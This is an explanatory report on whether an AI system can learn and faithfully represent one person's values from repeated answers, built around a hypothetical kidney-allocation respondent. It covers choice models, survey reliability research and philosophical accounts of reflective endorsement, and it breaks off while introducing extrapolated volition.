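# Can an AI System Learn and Faithfully Represent One Person's Values from Their Answers over Time?

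## What it means to learn a person's values from their answers

Developers can train an AI system on the answers one person gives over many sessions, then ask it to answer, advise or decide as that person would. It is harder to tell whether the system has learned the person's values than whether it predicts their answers. Maya, a respondent invented for this report, attends five sessions over two weeks. In each session she looks at sixty pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and says which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. Some pairs come back in later sessions, and she doesn't always pick the same patient. In a sixth session a year later, she gives much less importance to whether a patient has children. When asked why, she says that a parent's life shouldn't count for more than anyone else's.

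Her task copies real experiments, such as those in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) and the larger study *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). *Moral Change or Noise?* described each patient by eight features, including the number of child dependents, the life-years a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis and past violent crimes.

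AI researchers use the term "value learning problem" for the general task of building systems that first learn human values and then act on them (Sotala, 2016, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*). Learning one person's values has proposed everyday uses as well as medical ones. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, want software that could decide for a user whether to turn down the thermostat or offer an earlier booking slot to a stranger in a wheelchair.

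### Answers, preferences, moral judgements and values

An answer is a single choice, rating or statement recorded in response to one question. Maya's answer to pair 17 in her second session is "patient A", and the record holds nothing else about it.

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Maya prefers X to Y". In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) adds that preferences in the economists' sense are total, meaning that they reflect everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. He distinguishes preferences from choices because choices also depend on beliefs. If Maya misreads patient B's thirteen extra life-years as three, she may choose patient A even though, between the two patients actually described on the screen, she prefers B.

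Some theorists deny that a person's choices can differ from their preferences. Revealed preference theory, in its strict form, defines preferring A as choosing A, and Donati and colleagues model their approach on the idea that a person prefers whatever they choose whenever they have the opportunity. On that definition, if Maya picks A today because of a misreading and B on Thursday, she has no settled preference between them. Hausman would say she preferred B all along. A system that sees only her choices can't tell which description is right, because the record doesn't show that she misread.

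A moral judgement is a claim about what ought to happen, whoever is deciding. Even if Maya regularly picks the patient who drank less, she might well say no when asked whether a hospital ought to take drinking into account. The kidney task makes choices hard to distinguish from moral judgements, because its question is already which patient *should* get the kidney, but researchers can measure the two separately. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not, and then had a separate group of 289 people choose between patients. Detecting when someone chooses against their own stated judgement requires asking the same person both questions, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did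 in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each interviewee first said which features should count, and then faced a pair in which two of those features favoured different patients.

A value is what a person treats as important across many situations. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) uses this breadth to distinguish values from attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or objects. He also holds that people rank their values by importance, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what they do. If Maya values the welfare of children, that should show in how she votes and what she gives money to. The kidney task covers only one situation where that value applies. Her choices for parents would also fit other values, such as a wish to spread a benefit over as many people as possible or respect for a tradition that puts family first. Even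 careful answers to sixty pairs a session won't show which of these values explains her choices.

Sotala thinks value shouldn't be defined in terms of preferences, because the standard concept of a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. In his example from American law, landowners once controlled everything above their land, without limit. When aircraft arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court limited that right, presumably because the restriction did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. Someone who had recorded only the preference for unlimited height could never have worked out that change. Maya's record also leaves out her reasons. If a new treatment made waiting for a kidney painless, her past choices wouldn't show whether years on the waiting list should still count.

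### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice model is a formula that turns weights on the features of two options into the probability of choosing each. The one that recurs in the kidney studies is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that Keswani, Cousins and colleagues use, each patient has a score, the weighted sum of their features, and the gap between the two scores sets the odds:

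$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F \,(A_F - B_F)$$

Here $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature $F$ (years, children, drinks), and $\beta_F$ is the weight Maya puts on that feature. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A.

Suppose Maya's weights are 0.1 for each life-year gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, B has one more dependent child than A, and they match on everything else. The extra years add 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to A's side and the extra child adds 0.5 to B's, so A's score is 0.5 higher. The odds of choosing A are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so Maya picks A about 62% of the time.

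The ratio between the weights is an exchange rate, with one child counting for as much as five life-years. The overall size of the weights measures how consistently Maya acts on that rate. If both weights doubled, the exchange rate would stay the same, but the score difference would become 1.0 and she would pick A 73% of the time. Her weights would therefore differ between a session where she was attentive and one where she was bored, even if her priorities were identical, and anyone comparing the raw weights could mistake boredom for a change in her values.

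Under this model, Maya will also sometimes reverse her choice even when nothing about her has changed. If she meets the 62% pair twice and the two choices are independent, she gives the same answer both times only about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). If A stood to gain thirty extra years instead of ten, she would pick A 92% of the time and give the same answer both times about 86% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measure how hard a pair is for a particular person by the score difference, with a difference closer to zero meaning a harder pair.

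All of this assumes that Maya decides by adding up weighted factors. She may instead take children into account only when both patients would gain at least five years. No set of weights on years and children reproduces that rule, but other types of model can. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compares its own model with Bradley–Terry, decision trees and neural networks, among others. It runs every comparison on one participant's data at a time, on the grounds that moral judgements vary so much between people.

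### Three ways to train on answers

The simplest method is to fit the weights to one person's choices. A program searches for the values of $\beta$ that make Maya's recorded choices most probable, and stores only those eight numbers, which anyone can read. To update them, the developer runs the fit again with the new answers included and must decide how much the old ones should count. Maya's first five sessions supply 300 pairs and her return visit supplies 60, so a fit that treats all pairs alike draws five-sixths of its evidence from choices she made a year ago. The developer can drop the early sessions or count them for less, but the estimate will be noisier. The weights also apply only to features of kidney patients, so they can't be used to predict whether Maya would report a colleague for fraud.

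Fine-tuning a language model gets around that limit, at least in principle. It means training an existing model further on new examples, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it produces text more like those examples. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan and colleagues (2024) train a small set of extra parameters on each user's history and plug it into a base model that all users share. Maya's history would then shape her own plug-in, but nobody could read the 0.5 for children from its parameters. For the same reason, it would be awkward to remove the influence of one answer she regrets. Developers update a plug-in by training it again, and training one for every user takes a lot of computation. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) proposes to replace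 that training with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters. It produces the plug-in from a user's profile or history in one pass, so developers could update the plug-in by revising the profile and generating it again.

A fine-tuned model may contain no information about the person it imitates. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of all their participants' data, pooled together, and it predicted individuals less accurately than neural networks trained on each person separately. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so this result may not apply to current models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a much newer model on other participants' answers to the questions they wanted to predict, and supplied each person's own material separately. The training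 taught the model how people's life stories generally relate to their survey answers.

The remaining route leaves the model's parameters unchanged and places the person's record in the prompt, the text a language model reads before it responds. In the most detailed of Park and colleagues' simulations, the prompt contains one person's survey answers, the transcript of an interview of about two hours, which averages about 6,500 words, and an instruction to imitate that person. Because the record is plain text, Maya could read it, delete a line or date an entry, and the change would take effect at the next question. She can see much less of what the model does with the text. When her record doesn't cover a question, the model has to rely on patterns from other people's writing, and its answer doesn't show which parts came from her.

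The record can also be a summary of a person's answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read a person's past ratings and write a value profile, a short description in ordinary English of the values that might explain them. They then compared how well another model predicted that person's remaining ratings from the profile, the past ratings, or demographic facts. The past ratings helped most, but the best profiles kept over 70% of their usable information on the four large datasets. Demographics mostly added little, except in a political opinion survey, where party affiliation was highly predictive. One advantage of a profile is that Maya can dispute it. But the process selects for sentences that predict her ratings, and she might not accept those sentences as a description of what she cares about.

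### What the system should get right

Whichever route developers take, they also have to choose a target for the system to learn. The least ambitious target is Maya's next answer. Developers can easily test this by holding back some of her answers and seeing whether the system reproduces them, though a model that passes may still not be faithful. A system that predicted her answers perfectly would also reproduce her lapses, including her careless choices.

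A more ambitious target is the set of weights behind her answers. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent a value system as weights over several values, which a program infers from behaviour or from pairwise comparisons. They acknowledge the known problem that many different reward functions (formulas that score outcomes) can explain the same behaviour. Good study design helps with part of this problem. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues drew the patient features in all their non-repeated pairs independently and at random, so that children and life-years wouldn't vary together and make their weights hard to separate. They also asked the participants who finished all five sessions to score and rank the features themselves. Those answers can be compared with the fitted weights,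 though it isn't obvious which to believe when they disagree.

The last candidate is what Maya would endorse on reflection, after learning more, thinking longer and seeing her own inconsistencies. This is close to what philosophers call "ideally considered" preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoting Richard Arneson, describes these as the preferences a person would have with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. It adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out what anyone's ideally considered preferences are. Sotala illustrates the need for something like them with a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A record of the addict's choices would show only the desire for the drug.

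Maya's habit of picking lighter drinkers shows how far the targets can diverge. A system that predicts her next answer should pick the lighter drinker. A fitted choice model gives drinking a negative weight, which describes her choices accurately but doesn't show whether she values sobriety or just uses drinking as an easy tie-breaker. If on reflection she would say that drinking ought not to count, a system meant to represent the values she endorses should give it no weight, and will then mispredict her choices. A survey researcher who wants a stand-in for Maya has reason to prefer the predictor. If the system is going to make decisions in her name, I think the case for the predictor is much weaker.

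Which target makes sense depends partly on what a value is, and there are three main views. On the first, values last and answers are noisy, so the weight Maya gives to children existed before anyone asked, and each choice is an imperfect measure of it. On the second, people form their values as they answer, so the early sessions helped produce the weight they seemed to measure. On the third, only reflective values count, so the question about her sixth session is whether, after thinking it through, she would stand by what she now says about parents.

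## Lasting values behind noisy answers, or values formed in answering

Suppose Maya picks patient A when she sees pair 17 in her second session, and patient B when she sees it again in her fourth. If her weights are steady and one answer was a mistake, a system that averages over her answers gets closer to what she values. If she instead formed each answer from whatever the screen brought to mind, the average describes how she tends to respond to screens like this one, and there may be no lasting values behind her answers for the system to learn.

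Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether people hold lasting views or form them while answering, because theories of democracy assume that voters have opinions for politicians to respond to. Their evidence comes more often from questions about taxes and foreign aid than from questions about kidneys, but they too have to explain why people answer the same question in different ways.

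### Converse's panel and Achen's reply

Philip Converse's essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. Interviewers asked American voters the same policy questions roughly every two years over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side both times, but he had no repeated interviews with them to check this.

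A person's first answer predicted their third, given four years later, about as well as their second answer did, though the second and third were only two years apart. If opinions had evolved, the answers closer together in time should have been more alike. Converse thought that only one plausible model could produce this pattern, in which some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds. He concluded that much of the electorate had no meaningful belief about issues that elites had fought over for years. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises his account as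 saying that people without an opinion politely pick one of the options the interviewer offers.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were vague. Someone with a definite view on foreign aid still has to fit it to the interviewer's wording and a short list of response categories, and may choose a different category each time. Achen built a model that allowed for this vagueness, which he called measurement error, and applied it to the earlier findings. He found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the respondents.

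### How a fixed leaning produces changing answers

Achen's argument relies on the fact that a person can change their answer often without changing their mind, as Maya does on the pair where she picks patient A 62% of the time. In general, if she picks A with probability $p$ at every showing and one choice doesn't influence the next, the chance that two answers agree is:

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

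Two of her answers to the 62% pair would agree only 53% of the time, and two answers to a pair where $p$ is 0.88 would agree 79% of the time. So her weights could be completely fixed even if nearly half of her repeated answers disagree, provided the pairs are close calls for her.

The working paper *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) uses the other half of this formula, $2p(1-p)$, the chance that the answer changes. Jenke and King asked people the same two-option question twice within a single survey, so that no news could intervene, and put several similar questions in between. Most of the questions described two election candidates by a list of attributes, much as Maya's screens describe patients. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer. If all respondents were equally consistent, each would choose their usual side about 87% of the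 time.

They may not be equally consistent, though, and this is where Converse and Achen disagree. Take two imaginary populations that both match Converse's thirteen in twenty. In the first, 30% of people always give the same answer and the other 70% flip a coin. In the second, everyone has a usual side and takes it 77% of the time. In both populations, about 65% of people would give the same answer in any two interviews. A third interview doesn't distinguish the populations, because about 47% of people in each would give the same answer all three times. After four interviews, the figures are 39% in the first and 36% in the second. After ten, 30% of the first population would never have changed sides, compared with 8% of the second.

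So when researchers record answers only as one side or the other, they can't distinguish people without opinions from people with blurred ones using three interviews, but in principle they can with four. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites analyses of four-wave panels whose results fit Converse's account better than Achen's. A developer who works with one person is better placed than researchers on either side, because Maya can answer the same question ten times or more, as long as she isn't repeating an answer she remembers.

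### Heise's three-wave method

Two interviews are not enough to separate measurement error from real change in people's opinions. A correlation of 0.64 between their answers in the two interviews could come entirely from a question that measures stable opinions badly, or entirely from changes in opinion. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third interview can separate the two, under certain assumptions. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, explained his method and applied it to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households.

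Heise treats each answer as a true score plus an error. Reliability, written $\rho^2$, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. Stability, written $\beta$, is the correlation between people's true scores in two interviews. With interviews 1, 2 and 3, the correlations $r$ between the recorded answers are:

$$r_{12} = \rho^2\beta_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho^2\beta_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho^2\beta_{12}\beta_{23}$$

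Error weakens every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the interviews are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third interviews twice over. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Suppose the correlations are 0.64 between interviews 1 and 2, 0.64 between 2 and 3, and 0.512 between 1 and 3. The reliability is 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.512 = 0.8. Dividing 0.64 by 0.8 gives a true stability of 0.8 for each step, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from the first interview to the third. With the same correlations of 0.64 between adjacent interviews, the correlation between the first and third would have been 0.64 if opinions had not changed, and 0.41 if the question had measured them without error. The 0.512 lies between these values because opinions changed and the question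 also measured them with some error.

The method assumes that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in another, that the question is equally reliable every time, and that a person's first true score affects their third only through their second. Hout and Hastings suspect that the last assumption failed for employment. Their interviews took place in 2006, 2008 and 2010, with a recession in the middle. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than someone who had been out of work all along. For one item, the formula gave a reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1.

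Memory is a more serious worry for someone like Maya, whose first five sessions fall within two weeks. If people recall their last answer but not the one before it, the correlations between neighbouring interviews go up. If those correlations rise from 0.64 to 0.70 in the example, while the correlation between the first and third interviews stays at 0.512, the estimated reliability is 0.96 and the estimated stability from first to third is about 0.53. The respondents then seem more precise and more changeable than they are.

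Hout and Hastings estimated the reliability of 265 items. The median was 0.92 for facts such as age and education, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Reliability varied considerably among the values items, with a median of 0.84 for questions about sex and abortion and 0.49 for questions about race. The estimated stability of demographic and religious facts that can't change, such as where someone was born, was close to 1, as it should be if the method works.

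These figures measure how well a question distinguishes one American from another, not how consistently any one respondent answers it. A question on which nearly everyone agrees can have low reliability even if each person gives steady answers.

Heise's equations also do not explain the error. They treat as error whatever fails to carry over from one interview to the next. Converse found that the correlations between interviews were about the same over long gaps as over short ones. Under Heise's method, this pattern implies perfect stability and low reliability, which seems to support Achen, but the same correlations could appear if some respondents were answering at random. Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error" accounts for half or more of the variation in answers to typical attitude questions and that nobody has said what it consists of.

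### What averaging can and can't recover

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder made a simpler case for lasting opinions in 2008. If each answer is a true opinion plus random error, averaging many answers on related topics should cancel most of the error. They combined survey questions within broad areas, such as economic policy, and found that people's average positions were much more stable than their answers to single questions. Fitting a choice model to Maya's 300 choices relies on the same principle, since one mistaken choice can't move her estimated weight on children very far.

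Freeder and colleagues accept the finding but dispute the inference, because averaging removes random noise whatever its source. Even if Maya makes up each answer on the spot, her average will stabilize as the answers accumulate. The researchers therefore looked for a test where the two explanations predict different results. If vague questions cause the instability, averaging should steady everyone's answers to a similar degree, but if many people lack opinions, it should leave some groups' answers as unstable as before.

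Freeder and colleagues divided respondents in American and British panels by whether they could correctly say which party or candidate stood to the left of the other on each issue. Averaging four economic questions, instead of using just one, raised the correlation between interviews from 0.45 to 0.62. The correlation for the four-question average was 0.82 among people who placed the parties correctly on every issue and 0.34 among those who placed them correctly on none. They conclude that most of the instability lies in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

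Part of the gap could be a statistical artefact. People who know the parties' positions tend to hold more extreme views, and a wider spread raises a correlation by itself. But the result also held when the researchers counted who stayed on the same side. It is less clear what this means for learning a person's values, because some people hold steady views and learn where the parties stand because they care, while others learn their party's positions and repeat them. Freeder and colleagues take no position on which is more common. If someone repeats the party line, their answers will be stable, but a system trained on them will learn mostly about the party.

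### Reversals and order effects

Random error scatters answers in both directions, so the strongest evidence that people form preferences while answering comes from experiments in which changing the question shifts answers in a predictable direction.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in a pair gave a near-certain chance of a small win, such as $4, and the other about a one-in-three chance of a larger one, such as $16. Many participants chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price, and to the odds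 when choosing.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, using real money and tighter controls, but it persisted. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded against participants' inconsistent prices, so that each reversal cost the participants money, the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. People can settle on a consistent preference when they lose money by being inconsistent, but Maya loses nothing by being inconsistent in the kidney task. If she gave each patient a priority score out of 100 instead of choosing between two, her scores might imply a different trade-off between children and life-years, and neither format is obviously the correct one.

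The order of questions can have an even larger effect. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers began by asking whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most respondents favoured, the figure rose to 73%.

Even professional philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on which version they read first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found this effect with cases such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes one person into its path. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for other people, and the order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.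 In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand.

Both studies compared groups who read the cases in different orders. A difference between the groups shows that some people would have answered differently had the order been different, but it doesn't show which people, and many of the philosophers may have had verdicts that no ordering would change. Trolley cases are also designed to make plausible principles conflict, so they may be where moral judgement is least settled.

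A defender of lasting values can call all of these effects bias, meaning that the format pushes Maya's answers away from her true weight on children. That view is coherent and surely right for some effects, but calling something a bias requires a way to tell which answer is unbiased. If Maya misreads a number, she can look again and say she got it wrong. But if she reads the same two moral questions correctly in both orders and answers them differently, nothing in her record shows which order brings out her real view.

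### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman offer an account of both the random changes and the predictable ones. They define a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and they assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, a person averages the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Chance partly determines which ones do, but recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind, so earlier questions and the news can shift the answer.

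Under this model, a person can have a stable leaning without having a single opinion that they report in each answer. In Zaller and Feldman's example, 80% of someone's considerations favour the liberal side and 20% the conservative side. If only one consideration comes to mind each time, the person answers liberal 80% of the time in the long run. By the repeated-answer formula, two of their answers will agree 68% of the time. Someone with a fixed liberal opinion and a 20% error rate would produce the same pattern of answers, but their conservative answers would be errors, while Zaller and Feldman's respondent means every answer.

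Their evidence comes from a survey in which 457 people were interviewed in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds, while the other half talked through their thoughts before answering. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. This was typical, since mixed remarks within one interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer.

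People who made mixed remarks across the two interviews were more likely to change their answers. Among people who explained themselves after answering, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly divided, 50% to 59% did so, though each of these groups had at most eleven people.

This may not be cause and effect, because people who have just given an answer may produce reasons to suit it, so when the answer changes, the reasons change too. Respondents who discussed the issue before answering are a better test, and the pattern is weaker for them, at 73% to 88% for one-sided remarks and 54% to 63% for evenly divided ones. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to errors in classifying the remarks, which were more common for this half of the sample, but after-the-fact justification by those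 who answered first would produce the same difference between the two halves.

Jenke and King tested the theory more directly. If answers change because different considerations come to mind, putting the same lead-in question before both showings of a choice should bring up the same considerations and make the two answers agree more often. They tried five lead-ins, on subjects such as the candidates' age, race and gender. The lead-ins swayed people's answers but made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers between showings. This is evidence against Zaller and Feldman's account, at least for changes within a few minutes. It doesn't rule the account out, because one lead-in can't control everything a person thinks of, and the teacher had a month of news and experience between interviews.

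Jenke and King's explanation is that people choose partly at random even when they know what they think. In one experiment, they asked respondents to vote for candidates for four separate offices. For each office, they told respondents only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate. Voting for A every time gives the best odds, yet 45% of respondents didn't. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half departed from the best choice in this way. The researchers had supplied the belief, so a missing opinion or a vague question doesn't explain the result very well. Some respondents may have been hedging across the four offices, or may have assumed that the researchers wanted variety.

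Careful attention doesn't remove the randomness either. In their surveys, people who spent two seconds on a question answered almost at random. The rate of changed answers fell until people had spent about ten seconds, then levelled off at 22%, however long they took. If the same limit applies to Maya, no improvement in the screens will make her fully consistent on close pairs. Jenke and King also point out that when choice is partly random, a lasting disposition and a judgement formed when needed can produce identical records, so counting how often answers change can't show which of the two produced them.

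### Choice blindness

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people about moral positions they had never taken. 160 participants filled in a paper survey on a clipboard, rating how far they agreed with moral statements, some of which were general principles and others about current controversies. As the participants turned the page, a patch of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that a practice was morally acceptable now appeared to have agreed that it was wrong. The experimenters then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

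Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of the answer they had marked a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness". For anyone who wants to learn a person's values, the explanations matter more than the failure to notice. If Maya says that she chose patient A because a child needs a parent, she may have composed that reason to fit the choice, and she could have defended the other choice just as sincerely if the record had swapped the patients. The experiment is a good reason not to treat people's explanations as direct readings of their values, even though asking for explanations is an obvious way to deal with noisy answers.

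Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that political attitudes altered in this way were still different a week later, which suggests that defending a position can help to create it. But when Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran a large version in Argentina, the trick didn't change how people intended to vote, although it had in Sweden. Participants reported less confidence in the switched answers even when they hadn't noticed the switch, so part of their original view seems to have survived. Some answers were easy to manipulate and others very hard, depending on how strongly people agreed and how confident they were.

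### What more answers would reveal

On both views, Maya's record should become more orderly as it grows. If she picks A in a given pair with a fixed probability of 0.62, an estimate from 25 showings will typically be off by about ten percentage points, and an estimate from 400 by about two and a half. The same is true if she draws on a fixed stock of considerations each time. A developer who sees the estimate settle therefore knows that something is steady under those conditions, but can't yet tell what it is.

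The two views imply different results when the question format changes. If she had her values before answering, the weights estimated from her choices should match those estimated from her ratings, apart from noise and known biases the developer can correct. Changing the order of the features on the screen should make little difference. If she forms her values as she answers, each format will produce its own stable estimate, and collecting more data will make the differences between them clearer. Say she picks A 70% of the time when the screen lists life-years first and 50% of the time when it lists children first. A system trained on an even mix would settle on 60%, with growing confidence, though that figure is wrong for both screens.

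The views also differ on whether answering questions changes a person's values. On the lasting-values view, three hundred kidney choices measure Maya's priorities and might make her quicker or more careful. On the other view, they may give her priorities she didn't have before, as the altered answers in the Swedish surveys seem to have done. A developer could test this by giving the same new questions to two groups, one that has gone through five sessions and one that hasn't. If the practised group's weights differ on average, and aren't just more consistent, the sessions changed people's priorities.

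Each view fits only part of the evidence. Freeder and colleagues compared each respondent's answers on different issues. The same person was about twelve percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew where the parties stood on it. Attentiveness, age and education can't explain the difference, because they don't vary between one person's answers. Even respondents who didn't know the parties' positions had moderately stable views on abortion. Looking back on the book in which he developed the sampling model further, Zaller still thought its core was sound. But he thought he had understated the force of opinions that elites can't easily shape, including some that people may be unable to put into words for an interviewer.

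On a mixed view, people have settled values on some questions and unformed ones on others, and which questions are settled differs from person to person. Maya may have cared about life-years long before the study, but may never have thought about whether drinking before a diagnosis should count. A model that fits one weight to each feature doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, its developer would need to repeat some pairs in different orders and formats and record how much her weight for each feature changes. If a weight hardly changes, it is reasonable to treat her answers as noisy measurements of a value. If it changes with the format, a single weight would misrepresent her as having a settled view.

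Language models could make this mistake harder to spot. Jenke and King used Claude to generate 1,500 synthetic respondents, matched to their human respondents on demographics and politics, and gave them the same repeated questions. The synthetic respondents changed their answers far less often than the people did. A simulation of Maya with the same tendency would give steady answers about drinking even if she had never made up her mind.

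## The view that a model should hold what a person would endorse on reflection

Suppose Maya reads her record and is embarrassed by how often she picked the lighter drinker. She had been using drinking habits to settle pairs she found hard, and she doesn't think a hospital should do the same.

On reflection, Maya might withdraw an answer because she had misread a number or hadn't known a fact that would have changed her mind. She may also find that two of her answers rest on incompatible principles. Philosophers who define values by reflection conclude that a record of answers is only evidence about what a person values, and that an answer she would withdraw on reflection is poor evidence. They don't have to settle whether her values existed before the question, because reflection either removes mistakes from the record of existing values or, if she forms her values as she answers, gives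 her a better chance to form them than a few seconds in front of a screen.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls set out the best-known procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with their judgements about particular cases and sets aside any they made hesitantly, in fear or anger, or with something to gain. They then look for principles that would explain the remaining judgements. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they give up whichever they are less sure of. They go back to the cases with the revised principles and repeat the process until their judgements and principles agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In a more demanding version, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

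Maya might explain her choices about drinking with the principle that people who helped to cause their own illness should wait longer. But she also thinks a motorcyclist who crashed through carelessness should get the same treatment as anyone else. She is surer about the motorcyclist, so she drops the principle and can no longer use it to justify her choices about drinking. She then notices that she has also been marking patients down for past violent crimes, and she isn't willing to stop. She tries a narrower principle, that harm to others may count against a patient but harm to oneself may not. None of this reasoning appears in her 300 choices, which are all about kidney patients and so don't include the motorcyclist.

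Someone who starts from bad judgements can end with a coherent set of bad principles. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this the garbage-in, garbage-out problem. It is serious for anyone using reflection to find out what is right, but it matters less for a developer who wants to represent Maya, because if she keeps a prejudice after honest reflection, a faithful model of her will have it too.

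### Advice from a better-informed self

A person can reach equilibrium while ignorant of important facts. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) therefore imagined a version of the person who knows them. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell that from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

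Railton starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited imagination, and no failures in reasoning about means and ends. What A+ wants for himself may be useless to A. For instance, A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has it all. So Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

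Railton was defining what is good for a person, but Maya's choices are about strangers, so a developer applying his test to her has to ask what a fully informed Maya would want the actual Maya to choose for the patients. The answer need not be admirable, since Railton accepts that rather unappetising things may be essential to some people's flourishing because of how they are made.

Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) also relies on an adviser, but puts more conditions on what the adviser may want. In Smith's restatement, the adviser's beliefs must be free of ignorance and error, and the adviser's basic desires must be suitably general and form a maximally coherent and unified set. Smith also required that everyone who met these conditions would end up with the same basic desires, because he wanted morality to be the same for all. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*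 (1999) argued that Smith had no adequate grounds for requiring or expecting this agreement. Smith now calls that part of the book a failure and instead argues for objective morality from the nature of agency.

A model of Maya requires that the different ways she might reflect lead her to the same conclusions, because otherwise there is no single answer to what she would endorse. It doesn't require her to agree with everyone else.

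### Extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied this kind of idealisation to AI. In an example retold on the LessWrong Wiki, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where it is can work out that Fred would want box B if he knew too.

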